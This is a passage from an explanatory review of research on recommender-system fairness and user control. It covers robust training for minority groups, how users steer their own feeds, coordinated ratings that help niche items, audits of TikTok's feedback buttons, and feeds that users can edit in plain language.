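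To test the method on people, Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They collected feedback from 1,000 participants, each of whom typed ten tweets in one of the two dialects, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the two groups would grow or shrink. Robust training raised median satisfaction in the African-American English group, the minority, from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the Standard American English group.

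The minority also ended up more satisfied than the majority, although the method was only meant to protect it. Comments suggested that people valued help with slang more than help with common words, a difference the loss did not capture. In this case the gap between proxy and satisfaction helped the minority, but robust training does nothing to close it. The user who likes category 90 clicks on everything, so a system trained on clicks would count them among its best-served users and ignore them. In the example of suspenseful videos, the people the change hurt watched longest. If the loss were based on session length, robust training would prioritise improving the feed for everyone else.

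Random failures cause a different problem. Suppose every user gets a useless recommendation one time in ten. If each failure has a loss of 1 and every other recommendation has a loss of 0, every group has an average loss of 0.1, yet the robust measure is 1. The system would then concentrate on failures that happened by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that an attacker could create examples with high losses that look just like a neglected minority.

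Later versions make different compromises. Togashi, Oka and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Collaborative Filtering*, minimise the average loss among the least satisfied users. At a level of 10%, for example, a service with 100 users would minimise the average loss of the ten users with the highest losses. They adapted a fast form of matrix factorisation to make the method run on web-scale services, and in tests on real datasets it performed very well for the worst-served users. *Temporally and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Cold-Start Recommendation* (2023) describes a system that counters over-pessimism, the tendency to prepare for mixes of users that will never occur, by considering only mixes of groups that the operator has defined in advance. This makes the problem more realistic, but the system no longer protects a group that nobody has thought of.

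Protecting a group in every round of decisions may not protect it over time. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) reviews research in which fairness rules applied round by round failed over the whole period or harmed the disadvantaged group. Researchers have proposed methods that learn fair long-term policies, but these require the operator to know how decisions change the population or to try decisions at random while learning.

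### How one user can steer the system

Users often know things about their own satisfaction that the platform doesn't, and they can convey some of this through their behaviour. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) builds on the two-selves model to work out when this is worth the effort. The reflective self decides whether to open an item, and the impulsive self determines how long the user stays with it. The system maximises viewing time and, after each decision, updates its estimate of what kind of user it is serving.

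Suppose a tempting item keeps the user watching for 20 minutes and is worth 4 to them, while a better item keeps them watching for 10 minutes and is worth 5. If the user opens everything, the system will serve the tempting items. If they open fewer than half of the tempting items but still open all the better ones, the better items produce more viewing time, and even a system that optimises only viewing time should switch to them.

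The system first has to recognise such a user, which is difficult when most people prefer the tempting items. The user then has to refuse a tempting item completely, giving up 4 now to gain 1 on each later item. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only if the number of items the user plans ahead for exceeds

*r*₂ / (*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where *r*₁ is the value of the tempting item and *r*₂ that of the better one. Here the threshold is 5 items. If the tempting item were worth 4.9, it would be 50.

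A button for showing disinterest reduces this burden, even if pressing it has a small cost, *c*. If *q* is the viewing time of the better item divided by that of the tempting one, the threshold becomes

(*r*₂ − *q* *r*₁ + *c*) / (*r*₂ − *r*₁).

In the example, with *q* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.1, it falls from 5 items to 3.1. The user can press the button and still open almost half of the tempting items, so they give up much less while the system learns who they are.

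The button works here because the system already has information about how each kind of user behaves and what pressing it implies. Users must also know what each item is worth to them, which excludes anyone who can't say what they like before they see it. When many people share a preference for the better items, the system recommends those items by default and nobody has to plan ahead, so the burden of planning is heaviest for people with unusual preferences. Users who don't look far enough ahead never press the button, although they are the most likely to be stuck with tempting items.

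### When other users do the steering

A group too small to influence the system might get help from the majority. Fedorova and colleagues, who modelled a system that discards weak patterns of taste, also ask when majority users can rescue a niche item by deliberately rating it highly. Of the 100 recommendation platform users they surveyed, 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence what others saw.

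Suppose *m* members of the majority give the item a rating of η, and the system discards patterns with a strength below *k*. Their theorem guarantees that the item's fans will get it, and that nobody's recommendations will get worse, if η is lower than the rating each majority user gives their favourite item and

min(σ², η²*m* + *s*) − η*v*√*n* > *k*².

Here σ is the strength of the weakest majority pattern, *s* is the sum of the squared ratings the niche item already has, *n* is the number of popular items, and *v* is the highest total rating the helpers give to any one popular item. The theorem also assumes that the niche item's fans like nothing else.

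For example, suppose 100 popular films are each the only favourite of 1,000 people, who rate it 5, and 40 people rate a niche film 5. The popular patterns have a strength of 158 and the niche pattern has a strength of 32, so a cut-off of 100 removes the niche pattern. If seven fans of each popular film also rate the niche film 4, the left-hand side of the condition is 10,800, which exceeds 10,000. So 700 people out of 100,000 would be enough to meet the condition. If all 700 were fans of the same popular film, the condition would fail, because the system might confuse the two films' audiences.

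Fedorova and colleagues tested a much larger campaign with the Goodreads book recommender described earlier. They changed the training data so that 80% of readers of the most popular books also shelved one of ten neglected books and interacted with an earlier work by one of the neglected authors. The recommender then picked the right book in 145 of the 149 cases in which a reader wanted a neglected one, up from 47. The share of readers who got at least one right pick fell by no more than 0.2%.

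This remedy needs no change to the software, and in the model the extra ratings benefit a platform that values engagement. But somebody has to know what the minority likes, so it can't help a group whose taste nobody else has noticed. It also makes the helpers' ratings a less accurate record of their own tastes. Fedorova and colleagues leave open how far bots could use the same method to damage other people's recommendations.

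### Do feedback buttons work?

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's controls with automated accounts. They trained accounts to receive videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts so they could compare different reactions from the same starting point. Some copies skipped videos on the topic, while others watched them and marked them "Not Interested". Each stage lasted 200 videos, and the researchers ran the experiment five times per topic.

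Skipping videos and using the button both reduced unwanted content, and the button usually worked better. But users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video to find it. When accounts started watching the topic again, it came to dominate many of their feeds, though sports betting did so less often than the other two topics.

Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, but the system can't distinguish a relapse from a change of mind. If it brings the topic back, one evening of impulsive viewing can undo a considered decision. If it keeps the topic out, it overrides what the person is now choosing to watch, which could be called paternalistic. A setting that lasts until the user changes it avoids much of this problem, because the user made the rule and can cancel it.

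These findings may not hold for long. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests after three years and got substantially different results. Watching influenced the feed most, and data from TikTok suggested that the recommender may sometimes have ignored explicit actions.

A button also has little value unless the system acts on it. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) reports a several-month test with adults in the United States and Canada. The new system suggested feedback buttons suited to the post and used a language model to carry out the request. These buttons accounted for 76% of interactions with the controls, and the full system improved feed quality. When the researchers added only the buttons, people clicked 3.3% more often, but feed quality did not improve significantly.

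### Feeds that users can edit in plain language

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system for Instagram and Facebook that uses a language model to turn a person's recent activity into a list of interests in ordinary words. The system checks each interest against the person's history and displays some of them, and the user can add or remove entries. It stores these edits separately from its own guesses, so later viewing doesn't change them. In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests as accurate.

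To find out what makes an edit take effect, the researchers removed parts of the system one after another for randomly chosen users and measured the share of newly added interests that brought at least one matching video later the same day. This share fell by 8.7 percentage points when they removed the ranking boost for new interests, 11.1 when they removed reserved places near the top, and 13.7 when they removed the dedicated search for matching videos. A platform that only reordered the videos it had already selected would therefore lose much of the benefit.

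This could solve the problem for the user who wants films from Spain, Mexico or Colombia, because they can type a category that no designer thought to include. It helps less if the user likes category 90 and can't describe what the films have in common. Someone who watches compulsively could remove a topic in a reflective moment, if they opened the settings. The experiment measured whether users received matching videos, which does not establish that they were more satisfied.

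Evidence on satisfaction is more limited. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) uses a language model to predict how a user would judge each item given their written request, and combines that prediction with predicted engagement. In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, participants felt more in control and more satisfied than with traditional controls. The result is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and people who join such a study may be unusually willing to write requests.

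A larger test suggests that chronically dissatisfied users might miss out. *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (2025) describes a three-month experiment in which shoppers on a large Asian e-commerce platform could tell the homepage feed what they wanted. The researchers grouped users by how often they had given negative feedback in the past. The largest improvement, 3.3%, was among people who had given it 20 to 49 times. Among the chronically dissatisfied, negative feedback rose by 1.6%. The researchers concluded that these users need changes to the product that go beyond more accurate recommendations.
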